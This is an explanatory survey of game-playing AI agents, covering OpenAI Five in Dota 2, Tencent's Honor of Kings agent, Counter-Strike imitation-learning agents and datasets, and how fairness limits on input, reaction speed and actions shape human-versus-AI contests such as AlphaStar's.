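Choosing heroes gave OpenAI Five an advantage in some games. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, few enough to estimate the chance of winning with each one in advance. The program then picked the hero that gave it the best chance if the opponent made the strongest possible reply. After OG's first choice in the first game, its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. Professionals normally choose from more than a hundred heroes and had little experience with such a small set. But hero selection can't explain the whole record,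 because in five of the twelve straight wins either the line-ups were fixed beforehand or both sides played the same heroes.

OG were the reigning champions, though Irpan (2019) notes that one ranking placed them about 11th in the world at the time. He doubts this matters much, because OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams and was still improving. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said afterwards that his team would surely win at least one game in five and would win very reliably if it could play fifty.

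How much long-term planning contributed to the victory is less clear. Dotabuff (2019), a Dota 2 statistics site, attributes the win mostly to correct split-second decisions in fights, such as which enemy to attack and how long a hero could survive. It also credits the agent's unusual strategy of buying its heroes back early and often, which kept constant pressure on OG. The agent could afford this because gold was spread evenly among its heroes. The experiments with longer horizons show that the agent could learn from distant consequences, but a team that also wins most fights can win the match without an exceptional long-term plan.

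### The public Arena

In the public Arena of 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI Five won 7,215 of its 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, in some cases as soon as the heroes had been chosen. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mistakenly pairs the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate.

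The first human win came in the 459th game, after about six hours. ONE Esports reports that the winners, the Thai professional team Alpha Red, needed 45 minutes. One team took ten of the 42 human wins. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32, and at least 24 of them won only once. GamesBeat reports that the 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, well above the 5,000 that OpenAI put at about the 95th percentile.

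The team with ten wins has the best-documented method. According to ONE Esports, its players avoided group fights and attacked buildings in different lanes, a tactic known as split-pushing. They killed enemy creeps before the creeps could reach their own base, because buildings are much tougher when no enemy creeps are nearby. They used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to attack a building and escape. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before OpenAI Five defended it properly.

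This strategy avoided the fights in which OpenAI Five was strongest and made it defend several places at once. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so players could also practise against an opponent that didn't change. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that more training might teach the agent to deal with invisibility but couldn't correct weaknesses in the scripts.

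Split-pushing was a weakness, but hard to exploit. Although players shared their discoveries on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, very few teams won twice. The one-on-one bot of 2017 had lost to odd tricks much more easily. But four days is a short time to study a new opponent, and N0tail's prediction about fifty games remained untested.

### Seventeen heroes out of 117

OpenAI Five only played a restricted version of Dota 2. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes then available, and both teams had to choose from those. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts handled item purchases, ability upgrades, the courier and the selection of items to keep at hand.

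The hero restriction is the most important one. Every hero has different abilities, and players have to know how each combines with teammates and how to counter it. A full pool of 117 heroes allows about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs of teams, more than four billion times as many as a pool of 17. Irpan also regretted the small pool because a strategy that works among 17 heroes may fail in the full game, so professionals could learn less from watching.

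OpenAI's evidence on adding heroes is mixed. In a short experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and Berner and colleagues suggest the same might hold for a full run. But the experiment covered early training only and tested the agents with only five heroes. OpenAI also spent several weeks training the real agent with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but was improving too slowly to be ready for OG. The second result is the better guide to professional play because it comes from an agent close to that level.

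### Forty heroes in Honor of Kings

Tencent, the publisher of the mobile MOBA Honor of Kings, worked on the problem in its own game. It first built a one-on-one agent, described in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using 1,064 graphics processors and 600,000 processor cores. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the work to five-on-five matches with a pool of 40 heroes, which allows about 214 billion pairs of teams.

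Tencent's main change was to introduce the hero combinations gradually. It divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two evenly matched teams. It first trained networks on these fixed match-ups, then trained a single larger network to reproduce the action probabilities and value estimates of these "teachers", a technique called distillation. After that, the combined network practised with random line-ups from the whole pool.

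The staged method took 336 hours to reach the target level. Training on random line-ups from the start, as OpenAI had done, was still 400 Elo points short after 480 hours on the same hardware. With 20 heroes, both methods reached the target, the staged one in 144 hours and the other in 192. The order of training therefore mattered more with the larger hero pool.

A larger pool also means that a program can no longer choose heroes by examining every possible draft, as OpenAI's did. Tencent used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only the more promising sequences of picks, and a network that estimated how good each partial draft was. Teams chosen this way won 68% of matches against teams of the heroes with the highest individual win rates.

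Between February and April 2020 the agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams, who could pick any of the 40 heroes and were encouraged to use their best ones. In May it played the public for five days and won 97.7% of 642,047 matches. OpenAI Five had a higher win rate, but OpenAI let anyone play, while Tencent admitted only players at about the game's highest rank. With so many matches, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent still lost 14,767 times, and we can't tell from the average whether some players had found a reliable way to win.

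Forty heroes were fewer than half of the 101 in Honor of Kings at the time, and Tencent was training an agent for the rest when it published. The result doesn't transfer directly to Dota 2, which has different heroes, items and maps. But it suggests that OpenAI's hero pool was small because of its training method and schedule, and that reinforcement learning can handle a larger one.

OpenAI retired its agent from competition after the Arena without testing it on the full game. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still compares OpenAI Five's 17 heroes with Tencent's 40, which suggests that no well-known system had played Dota 2 with the full pool of heroes by then. The claim that AI has beaten the world champions at Dota 2 therefore applies to a version with 17 heroes, and an agent's strength with the full pool is still an open question.

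## What Counter-Strike tests: sight, aim and navigation

OpenAI Five received the position of every visible hero as data, but a Counter-Strike agent that plays from the screen has to find enemies in the image, tell them apart from teammates and aim at them before they fire. It also has to navigate streets and buildings that it sees only in first person. Researchers had already studied these skills in older shooters, which take far less computing power to run.

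### Doom and Quake III

ViZDoom, released in 2016, is a research tool that lets an agent play the 1993 shooter Doom from the screen image. Its makers used reinforcement learning to train networks on two small tasks. In one, the agent moved sideways and shot a monster across a room. In the other, it had to survive in a maze with a harmful floor by finding medical kits. Researchers later held deathmatch tournaments in ViZDoom. According to Pearce and Zhu, the strongest entries often used separate modules for moving and firing, and they played below human level. One simple improvement was to have the network also predict facts about the game, such as whether an enemy was in view, while it learned to play.

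DeepMind's Quake III agents (2019) also had to cooperate. In a version of the 1999 shooter, they played Capture the Flag, in which a team scores by carrying the enemy's flag back to its own base. The maps changed from match to match, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising one layout. The agents learned from about 2 billion frames, more than four years of play at 15 frames a second, and outperformed teams of people who knew shooters well.

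So agents could already aim, navigate and cooperate from pixels in a game with simple graphics. Counter-Strike's frames are harder to interpret and take much more computation to render.

| | Quake III agents | Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 84 × 84 pixels | 280 × 150 pixels |
| Mouse movements to choose from | 15 | 247 |
| Decisions per second | 15 | 16 |
| Frames used for learning | 2 billion | 5.8 million |
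| Source of the frames | The agents' own games | Games played by people |

Pearce and Zhu would have needed about four years to collect 2 billion frames at 16 frames a second on their one machine. They couldn't use old recordings instead, because many reinforcement learning methods need games played by the current policy.

### Turning a picture into a mouse movement

The first part of the agent's network comes from EfficientNetB0, an image classifier already trained to recognise objects in photographs. Classifiers usually discard much of the information about where an object is, because its label doesn't depend on its position, but an agent needs that information to aim. Pearce and Zhu used only the earlier stages of the classifier, which still divide the screen into an 18 by 10 grid. A memory layer combines this grid with those from earlier frames to capture how things are moving.

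The mouse was harder to handle than it sounds. A person can move it by any amount, so the obvious design is to predict the horizontal and vertical distances as two numbers and penalise the squared error. Suppose that half the recorded players turn left by 200 units at a pillar and the other half turn right by 200. A horizontal prediction x then has an average squared error of

½(x + 200)² + ½(x − 200)² = x² + 40,000,

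which is smallest at x = 0. The agent walks straight into the pillar, although nobody in the recordings did so. Pearce and Zhu saw this kind of averaging in their first experiments.

They replaced the two numbers with two menus of fixed steps. The network gives every step a probability p, and its error is −log p for the step the person took. At the pillar, it minimizes its error by giving each turn a probability of 50%, and the agent can then pick one. A menu with more steps allows more precise aim but leaves fewer examples of each step to learn from. The vertical menu stops at 50 units and the horizontal one at 300, because players turn around much more than they look up or down.

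The agent predicts each key and mouse axis independently, which can produce combinations that no player would choose. If players in some situation either step left to reload behind cover or stand still and fire, the network may give stepping left and firing each a probability of one half, and the agent may do both at once. Pearce and Zhu found that the simplification worked well enough in practice.

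The agent cannot perform several actions, including crouching, switching weapons and walking slowly. It receives no sound, and its cropped image excludes the radar, the clock and the health and ammunition displays. Supplying some of this information as numbers made little difference in deathmatch, which has no bomb timer or team plan. The clock and the radar matter much more in a full match.

Connecting the agent to the game took considerable engineering. Counter-Strike restricts automated control to prevent cheating, and key presses from many standard Python packages did not register, so Pearce and Zhu used a different Windows library. To label their recordings, they read the watched player's position and speed from the computer's memory, a technique usually associated with cheats, but they never gave the agent information that a human player would lack. Valve approved the use of the datasets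 and code for research.

Other developers now use one agent to play many games in the same way, by seeing the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind (2026) describes SIMA 2, which plays No Man's Sky and Valheim this way and needs no game interface. It follows instructions in ordinary language rather than trying to maximise a score, so its results can't be compared with a kill count in Counter-Strike.

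### Strangers' games, then an expert's

Pearce and Zhu trained the agent in two stages. The first used the 95 hours of strangers' games, collected by a script that followed whichever player on the server was doing best. The second used 3.3 hours from one player in the top 10%, recorded with exact key presses. This player had the sound off and the radar covered, and could use only the actions available to the agent. For some clips, the researchers ran the game at half speed to make the play cleaner.

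The table gives kills per minute and, in brackets, kills per death. In aim training, the player stands still while unarmed enemies run closer, so the player cannot die. A separate version of the agent, trained on 45 minutes of expert clips, plays this mode.

| Player | Aim training | Against medium bots | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, strangers' games only | 4.31 | 2.23 (1.04) | 0.68 (0.22) |
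| Agent, with expert clips | 26.86 | 3.72 (2.09) | 1.43 (0.59) |
| Person who seldom plays games | 14.32 | 2.38 (0.90) | 0.75 (0.27) |
| Casual player | 26.21 | 3.51 (2.48) | 1.64 (0.64) |
| Strong player (top 10%) | 33.21 | 7.80 (4.33) | 4.27 (2.34) |

The final version of Pearce and Zhu's agent killed medium bots twice as often as they killed it, but against people it died more often than it killed. Pearce and Zhu summarize the agent as matching the medium bot, which fits the version trained only on strangers' games. Each human result comes from one person playing for five or ten minutes per mode, so the comparison with a "casual player" is rough.

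In aim training, the agent got 81% as many kills per minute as the strong player, but in deathmatch against people it got only 33% as many. Most of the deathmatch gap therefore seems to come from finding enemies, choosing where to stand and surviving, rather than from hitting a target in plain view. The comparison isn't exact, because targets in aim training don't shoot back and the map has little clutter.

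After the first stage, in which it trained on the recordings alone, the agent made 0.68 kills a minute against people, far fewer than the people it copied. The recordings contain about 4.7 kills a minute (26,516 in 95 hours), partly because the script sought out the best player on each server. Still, Pearce and Zhu estimate that an agent trained without the recordings would need about 20 hours of expert clips to match one trained on the recordings and two hours of clips. The estimate is approximate because they extrapolated it from results at one, two and three hours.

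Training on more recordings did not always help. The best agent learned only from sequences in which the player held an AK-47, about a quarter of the data. Pearce and Zhu suggest that sniper play, for example, teaches habits poorly suited to a rifle. Their cleanest comparison supports this only weakly. The agent made 1.68 kills a minute when trained on AK-47 data and 1.61 when trained on all the data, a difference smaller than the measurement error. Adding sequences with the M4A1, a similar rifle, to the AK-47 data raised the rate to 2.16.

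All these deathmatch results come from one map, dust2. On three maps the agent had never seen, its rate against medium bots fell from 3.72 kills a minute to between 0.19 and 0.46. Ten minutes of recordings from each new map raised this to between 0.71 and 1.04. Much of the agent's apparent skill at navigation was knowledge of dust2, so how well an agent's score measures navigation in general depends on which maps it trained on.

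### How imitation goes wrong

Some of the agent's failures came from gaps in the recordings. When a player is hit, red bars show the direction of the shot, but spectators don't see them. The agent learned mostly from a spectator's view, so it rarely reacted to the bars. It also moved badly in a part of dust2 that people seldom visit. About once every ten minutes, it got into a position it couldn't recover from.

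Other failures involve memory. The agent soon forgot an enemy who stepped behind cover, and it didn't use the direction of its teammates' fire to work out where enemies might be. Pearce and Zhu trained it on six-second sequences and reset its memory after each one, so training did little to teach it to remember anything for longer.

The agent also copied human habits that are useless to a machine. It paused mid-turn, as players do when the mouse reaches the edge of the pad, and the version trained on strangers' games sometimes shot at chickens.

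More memory can cause a different problem, which imitation learning researchers call inertia. Suppose a player changes direction once a second and a network predicts the player's movement sixteen times a second. A network that always repeats the previous movement is right 15 times out of 16 in training, but it can't play because it misses every turn. A low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a cloned agent will do well in a match.

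For Pearce and Zhu, playing like a person was a goal in itself, and they needed a way to measure it. They divided the map into a 60 by 60 grid, recorded how much time each player spent in every square, and compared the results using the earth mover's distance,

D = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ.

Here fᵢⱼ is the share of time moved from square i to square j to turn one pattern into the other, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the squares, and the minimum is over all ways of making that change. Two identical patterns have a distance of 0. The final agent's distance from the expert's pattern was 0.35, and the built-in bot's was 0.64. The distance measures only where an agent goes, so an agent could score well while losing every fight.

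### Moving a whole team

Deathmatch requires little teamwork. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied team movement and left seeing and aiming to other software. Their bot, MLMove, plays Retakes, a practice mode that starts with the bomb planted and 40 seconds left on its timer. Up to three players guard the bomb and up to four try to defuse it. The researchers again used only dust2, gave everyone the same type of weapon and removed grenades.

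The training dataset, CSKnow, comes from 1,156 hours of professional matches. It includes only the 123 hours in which the bomb was planted and both teams had at least one player alive. These hours cover more than 17,000 rounds and 2,292 players.

The network receives each player's position and team, which bomb site is in play and how much time is left. It is a transformer, a type of network that lets each item in a list draw on information from all the others. Its description of player i becomes

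Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ holds information about player j and the weights αᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, determine how much that player matters to player i. The network drops dead players from the sum. A defender's next step can then depend on which entrance a teammate is already watching.

For each player, the network chooses among 97 movements: 16 directions at three speeds, with or without a jump, plus standing still. Handwritten rules turn the choice into key presses and do all the aiming and firing. To avoid inertia, Durst and colleagues gave the network only the current situation. When they added earlier positions, the bots moved less like professionals, and the distance between the two groups' movement patterns rose from 8.2 to 11.8.

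The design needs little enough computing power for a commercial game. One processor core takes 8 milliseconds to choose movements for all the players, and the game needs new ones only every 125 milliseconds. Training takes an hour and a half on one graphics card. Pearce and Zhu's agent, by contrast, needs a graphics card for every player it controls.

MLMove's task is also easier in that the network receives the positions of all players (up to ten), including enemies that a given player couldn't see. Its good positioning is therefore weak evidence that it could work out where hidden opponents are.

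### Judging movement by eye and by distance

Durst and colleagues asked fifteen people to judge how human the movement looked. The evaluators' experience ranged from none to the game's highest rank, which five of them had reached. Each watched the same eight situations played by professionals, by MLMove, by a bot that a skilled player had spent months writing, and by the game's built-in bots. They saw the map from above, with players visible through walls. Without knowing which version was which, they ranked the four from most to least human.

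The professionals ranked first, followed by MLMove, the handwritten bot and the built-in bots. Durst and colleagues report that MLMove's TrueSkill rating was 16% to 59% higher than the other bots' ratings. The percentages mean little because the zero point of a TrueSkill scale is arbitrary, but the order was statistically clear. Expert evaluators noticed MLMove players "trading", which means killing an enemy who is fighting a teammate. They also saw them jitter back and forth, re-check areas they had already cleared and hang back when a teammate attacked.

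The researchers then had each kind of bot play against itself in 1,430 situations from professional matches and compared the results with the professionals' play. The first four rows of the table are earth mover's distances. The last two show how far the bots' frequency of a team manoeuvre was from the professionals'. In every row, lower values are closer to human play.

| Measure | MLMove | Handwritten bot | Built-in bot |
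|---|---|---|---|
| Where players spend their time | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Where players score kills | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long players live | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Attackers approaching from several sides | 27% | 55% | 58% |
| Defenders spreading out to cover entrances | 13% | 42% | 87% |

MLMove came closest to human play on every measure except how long players lived, where the built-in bot was closer. Too many MLMove players survived the full 40 seconds because they played passively. The handwritten bot used the same aiming rules as MLMove but stopped moving whenever it saw an enemy. It needed fewer shots per kill than MLMove, and its players died sooner.

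None of these figures is a win rate against people. Durst and colleagues say that playing like an expert is a different goal from playing to win. They had experts play with and against the bots, but the players became too absorbed in the game to judge anyone's movement, and the study was inconclusive.

Durst and colleagues consider positioning the hard part and argue that rules can handle aiming and firing once the players are in place. This is right for software that reads enemy positions from the game, but an agent that plays from the screen still has to spot enemies and aim at them, which is the problem Pearce and Zhu worked on. A complete player needs to be able to both position itself and aim from what it sees.

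### Why recordings became the main contribution

Like Pearce and Zhu, Durst and colleagues had to infer which way players meant to move, because their logs of professional Global Offensive matches didn't contain movement commands.

Newer Counter-Strike 2 datasets avoid the guesswork because, as the AI company Reka explains, researchers can pair the first-person picture from a demo with the exact inputs that changed it. Filming people in the real world is expensive, and artificial scenes often lack variety. A demo of a professional match records every action of ten people pursuing goals in the same place.

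| Collection | Size | Contents | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and Zhu, 2021 | 95 hours | One player's view at a time, inferred actions | Imitate a deathmatch player |
| CSKnow, 2024 | 123 hours | All players' positions, inferred movements, no video | Predict a team's movement |
| X-Ego-CS, 2025 | 124 hours from 45 matches | All players' views, synchronised | Locate teammates and enemies from one player's view |
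| EgoCS-400K, 2026 | Over 10,000 hours, 400,000 videos | All ten views, with inputs | Train world models |
| RekaCS2-10k, 2026 | Over 10,000 hours, 600,000 videos | First-person views, with inputs | Train world models and agents that act in 3D spaces |

The hours in this table are not directly comparable because EgoCS-400K counts each of the ten players' views separately, while CSKnow counts an hour of play once, however many players are alive. The 400,000 videos in EgoCS-400K therefore come from about 40,000 rounds.

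The task in X-Ego-CS is a useful test in its own right. A good player builds up a picture of the whole map from a single first-person view, and Pearce and Zhu's agent was bad at this. Since the recording contains every player's true position, researchers can score guesses about those positions exactly, without running a match.

*OpenCS2*, another public collection, adds sound. It provides each player's view at 1280 by 720 pixels and 32 frames a second, with stereo audio mixed for that player's position and direction. It also includes the player's key presses and mouse movements for every tick, the game's smallest unit of time. An agent trained on it could learn to react to footsteps. The collection takes up 10.6 terabytes, so researchers have to store and process a lot of video instead of running the game.

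These collections are worth checking before training, to make sure the video shows what the player saw. A spectator's view can leave out the reason for a player's reaction. The missing damage bars in Pearce and Zhu's data are a small example.

### World models of Counter-Strike

A recording can't show what would have happened if the player had turned the other way. A world model tries to fill this in. It estimates

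p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next frame given the frames and actions so far. If a person supplies the actions and the model keeps generating frames, the result can be played like a game.

DIAMOND, published in 2024, learned to simulate Counter-Strike from Pearce and Zhu's recordings. It is a diffusion model, which generates each frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, guided by the last few frames and the player's actions. A person can walk around its version of the dust2 map and fire a weapon without the game running. The last few frames may not show where the player is, so someone who walks up to a wall and turns around may find a different part of the map.

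In principle, an agent could practise inside such a model instead of in the real game. DIAMOND trained agents this way for Atari games, but its Counter-Strike model was only a demonstration. That model runs at about 10 frames a second on a gaming graphics card, compared with about 200 for the real game, so it doesn't yet make practice faster.

Developers have begun to build on Reka's recordings too. *CS2 Latent World Model (MIRA-style)* generates frames that respond to the keyboard and mouse, though the model is small and blurry, according to its own description. *CS2 Match-Level Hierarchical World Model (scale300)* predicts compact numerical summaries of frames instead of the frames themselves. It learned from 300 matches, about 960 hours of individual players' views. It follows a player through a whole match so that information from one round can carry over to the next.

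The second model receives only the screen image, without the radar or any game data. Small added networks then estimate facts such as the player's position from the model's internal numbers. This tests understanding better than checking whether the model's pictures look realistic, because a model can draw a convincing corridor in the wrong part of the map. If the player's position can be estimated accurately after several turns, the model has kept track of where the player went.

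### Syte-80M and the distance to professional play

In December 2026 the company Frisson Labs presented Syte-80M, an 80-million-parameter agent for Counter-Strike 2. The agent uses only information that a human player could see and has "realistic" reaction times, according to *AI trained on thousands of Counter-Strike 2 matches defeats Elite game bots* (Borja, 2026). *Counter-Strike 2* (Grumiaux, 2026) reports that Syte-80M trained on 2,000 professional matches and won 68% of its games against bots at the highest difficulty.

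That is a stronger opponent than the medium bots of 2021, and the limit on information rules out the easiest way to beat them. There is also more data. Based on the size of EgoCS-400K, 2,000 matches would supply roughly 20,000 hours of play if Frisson Labs used every player's view, about 200 times what Pearce and Zhu recorded.

Syte-80M won 68% of its games against the built-in bots, so it lost about one in three. Grumiaux adds that its results against people were quite different. Pearce and Zhu's agent showed the same pattern, beating medium bots two to one and losing to people. Durst and colleagues found that the built-in bots of Global Offensive often fought in the open, a mistake that experienced players avoid. An agent that shoots well can exploit this mistake without having learned much about positioning.

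Agents are still far from professional five-against-five play. None of Pearce and Zhu's agent, MLMove and Syte-80M has matched a professional team over a full match, which OpenAI Five did in its restricted version of Dota 2. The strong player in Pearce and Zhu's comparison scored three times as many kills a minute as their agent, and that player was only in the top 10%, well short of a professional. MLMove moves a team convincingly for up to 40 seconds on one map, with enemy positions supplied and no grenades or money to manage. A professional team has to plan the whole round, including how to reach a bomb site that five people are defending, and repeat this on several maps against opponents who adapt.

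## Setting a fair contest: inputs, speed, opponents and scores

The organisers of a contest between an AI system and people must decide what the agent sees, how fast it may act, whom it plays and how the results are scored, and each decision affects what a win means.

### What the agent sees

The most demanding input is the screen image. An agent that gets only pixels has to recognise everything in them, so its results depend on its vision as well as the rest of its play. Even then, the agent and a human player have different advantages. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of checking whether an enemy is within range of a spell, which an agent can measure accurately from the pixels but a person has to judge by eye. People, however, recognise a coin or a fire and can guess, before playing at all, that they should collect the coin and avoid the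 fire.

A camera view gives the agent data instead of an image, but only about roughly what the screen would show. The agent doesn't have to recognise a Stalker, but it has to decide where to look, and it can miss an attack on its base while it watches a fight. The best players look around very quickly. *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* (飯田, 2026) describes a video of Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, a professional player of the MOBA League of Legends, switching his view 20 times in 7 seconds.

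Full data arrays list everything the agent's side can see anywhere on the map, though the fog of war still hides the rest. The agent never has to choose where to look or click on a unit to check its health, so a win is evidence of planning and control, but not of managing attention.

Canaan and colleagues object to treating pixels as the only legitimate input. They argue that this would have made game research wait for computer vision, even though spotting patterns of pixels is hardly what people admire in an expert player. The objection is weaker now than it was in 2019, because agents such as SIMA 2 play many games from the screen. The computation needed for rendering is still a good reason to give agents game data directly.

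### Reaction, rate and precision

Reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the agent's response. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a key when a light comes on, and longer when there are several possible responses. Programs can respond within a frame or two, so researchers often add a delay. Another method, "sticky actions", makes the agent repeat its previous action at random. Its inventors wanted to stop agents from memorising sequences of button presses in Atari games, but Canaan and colleagues note that it also prevents inhumanly fast reactions.

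Actions per minute (APM) measures how fast a player issues commands. An average over the whole match can hide short bursts. An agent that issues 200 commands a minute for nine minutes and 1,000 in the tenth averages 280, and the deciding battle may come in that tenth minute. A fair limit therefore has to cover short periods as well as the whole match.

Precision is harder to limit. Many human commands are repeated clicks or land slightly off target. Madan (2020) argues in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* that an agent with the same APM as a person can still get more done because it wastes fewer actions. If both issue 300 commands a minute, and a third of the person's but none of the agent's are redundant, the agent issues 50% more useful commands.

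### The dispute over AlphaStar

In January 2019, DeepMind announced AlphaStar's ten wins over TLO and MaNa. It reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. On these figures the agent looks slower than its opponents, and DeepMind concluded that it won through better decisions.

Many players disagreed. Holding down a key to repeat a command had inflated TLO's average, while AlphaStar's rate rose above 1,000 APM in some battles. Its developers said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that they had capped it at 600 APM over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods, and had based these numbers on human play. The five-second cap allowed 50 actions. An agent that used all 50 within two seconds would be acting at 1,500 APM, and each action could be a different, useful order.

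The clearest example came in the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar built a large force of Stalkers, which can "blink", or teleport a short distance. Madan describes the front row taking some damage and then blinking to the rear before the enemy could kill it. People do this too, but they can't time and place it as exactly. Stalkers normally lose to Immortals, which MaNa had built, so AlphaStar's control overturned a match-up that human players rely on. Speed can therefore also distort the evidence about strategy, because an agent with superhuman control has less need to choose the right units, and people may not be able to use the strategies it finds.

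Canaan and colleagues cite one commentator who welcomed this result because AlphaStar's methods were meant to help with real problems, where a system should make full use of its strengths. That is a good reason not to slow a system down in practical use, but it doesn't show whether AlphaStar planned better than MaNa.

Critics also objected that AlphaStar could see every visible unit at once, while MaNa and TLO had to keep moving their cameras. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar had shifted its attention from place to place about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals.

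The camera prototype's loss to MaNa is weak evidence that AlphaStar had depended on the wider view, since the prototype had trained for only a week and the loss was a single game. MaNa repeatedly flew Immortals to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept bringing its army home to deal with them. This looks more like poor planning than a failure to see the attack. In DeepMind's internal tests, the camera version was almost as strong as one with the wider view.

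For the ladder games later that year, DeepMind tightened the limits. The table compares them with the earlier ones and with OpenAI Five's.

| | AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa | AlphaStar on the ladder | OpenAI Five against OG |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units at once | Camera, with some exceptions | All visible units at once |
| Reaction delay | About 350 ms on average | 110 ms of processing, plus the wait until the agent next looks | About 217 ms on average |
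| Limit on actions | 50 in any 5 seconds, with lower rates over longer periods | 22 different actions in any 5 seconds | One decision per hero every 133 ms |

The ladder version's delay depended on when something happened, because the agent decided in advance when to look at the game again, and waited 370 milliseconds on average. If an enemy appeared just before it looked, it could respond in 110 milliseconds, faster than a person, but it would not see an enemy that appeared just after until its next look. For an event at a random moment, the average wait was at least half of 370 milliseconds, so the average response took at least 185 + 110 = 295 milliseconds.

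The camera limit hid some information about enemy units outside the view and let the agent place buildings only inside it. The agent could still select its own units anywhere on the map, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it could target places outside the view more accurately than a person could. Inside the view it was less accurate than a person, because it chose locations from a grid of 256 by 256 points. Madan adds that it could click on objects at the edge of the screen when only a few of their pixels were showing.

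Vinyals and colleagues tested the new action limit by having the imitation-trained agent play against itself under different limits. The chosen limit didn't reduce its win rate. This test probably understates the limit's effect on the final agent, because an agent that only imitates people has never learned to exploit superhuman speed.

TLO, who had advised DeepMind, said that the final version's control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman. That version still placed above 99.8% of ranked players, so its ladder record is better evidence of strategic skill than the ten wins announced in January. Comparing the two results doesn't reveal how much the January version's speed and view contributed to its wins, because DeepMind had also changed the training.

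### OpenAI Five's view and reactions

OpenAI Five kept its full view of the visible map throughout. Canaan and colleagues explain that it used data such as the health and attack strength of every visible unit for each decision, while a person has to click on units one by one to read them. The agent also specified an ability and a target directly, while a person has to press keys and move a mouse, which is less precise. An article in Motherboard called these advantages "basically cheating" and compared the agent to a team with telepathy and programmable mice. Human players have been disqualified from tournaments for using such mice.

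OpenAI raised the agent's reaction delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds before its first public matches in August 2018. OpenAI reported seeing no change in how the agent played and attributed the agent's strength to teamwork. The AI researcher Mike Cook still noticed the agent interrupting spells and combining powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for people.

Both observations can be right, because the same delay restricts a program less than a person. Someone waiting for a known signal can respond in about 200 milliseconds. A player in a Dota 2 team fight takes longer, because they have to notice which of five enemies is casting, recognise the spell, choose a reply and move the mouse. OpenAI Five received all the relevant data at once, and its delay didn't grow when the screen became crowded.

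It is still uncertain how much OpenAI Five's reactions mattered. Dotabuff's account of the OG match credits split-second decisions in fights, whereas OpenAI emphasizes teamwork. Developers can test such claims by retraining an agent with reaction delays of, for example, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds and reporting its win rate at each. If the win rate hardly falls as the delay increases, fast reactions were probably not the main reason for the agent's success.

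### Seven dimensions of fairness

Debates about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five mostly concern what the agents could see and do. Canaan and colleagues list these as two of seven dimensions on which a contest can be unfair. The examples in the last column apply their scheme to both systems.

| Dimension | Do both sides have... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the same information in the same form? | OpenAI Five received every visible unit's health as a number |
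| Output | the same actions, speed and precision? | AlphaStar could control Stalkers more exactly than MaNa |
| Experience | the same amount of practice? | OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 |
| Knowledge | access to the same knowledge compiled by others? | AlphaStar trained on 971,000 human replays, while MaNa had none of its games to study |
| Compute | the same computing power? | AlphaStar trained on 384 AI chips but could play on one graphics card |
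| Psychology | the same exposure to nerves and fatigue? | A professional can tire or panic on stage, but an agent can't |
| Common sense | the same knowledge of the world outside the game? | People guess what an unfamiliar object does from how it looks |

People apply these standards unevenly to humans and machines. Human competitions regulate input and output, for example by banning some equipment, but most other differences between players count as skill. Spectators praise a player who knows more or stays calmer than an opponent, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

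Canaan and colleagues conclude that no comparison between a person and an AI system can be completely fair. Removing some differences would make little sense. For example, developers could add random errors to imitate nerves, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. Other differences, such as experience, come from how the system learned. An agent would need a human body and a human past to equal a person in every respect.

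Trying to make a match fair by changing the tools each side may use also leads to absurd results. A chess program can look up stored openings and simulate future positions. If a human opponent may use the same aids, they could end up playing the moves of an identical program, and the match would no longer involve a human player in any useful sense. If the organisers instead ban every technique that seems mechanical, they will eventually have to ban the program itself, because all of its techniques are calculation.

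The seven dimensions also don't all matter equally. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones on the board, but giving it a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player or its match with Lee Sedol fairer. Moving the mouse accurately, however, is central to Counter-Strike. Canaan and colleagues borrow a test from robot football, where organisers try to preserve the "essence of the game" so that, if the robots win, most people would agree that they won at football.

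### What a limited contest can still show

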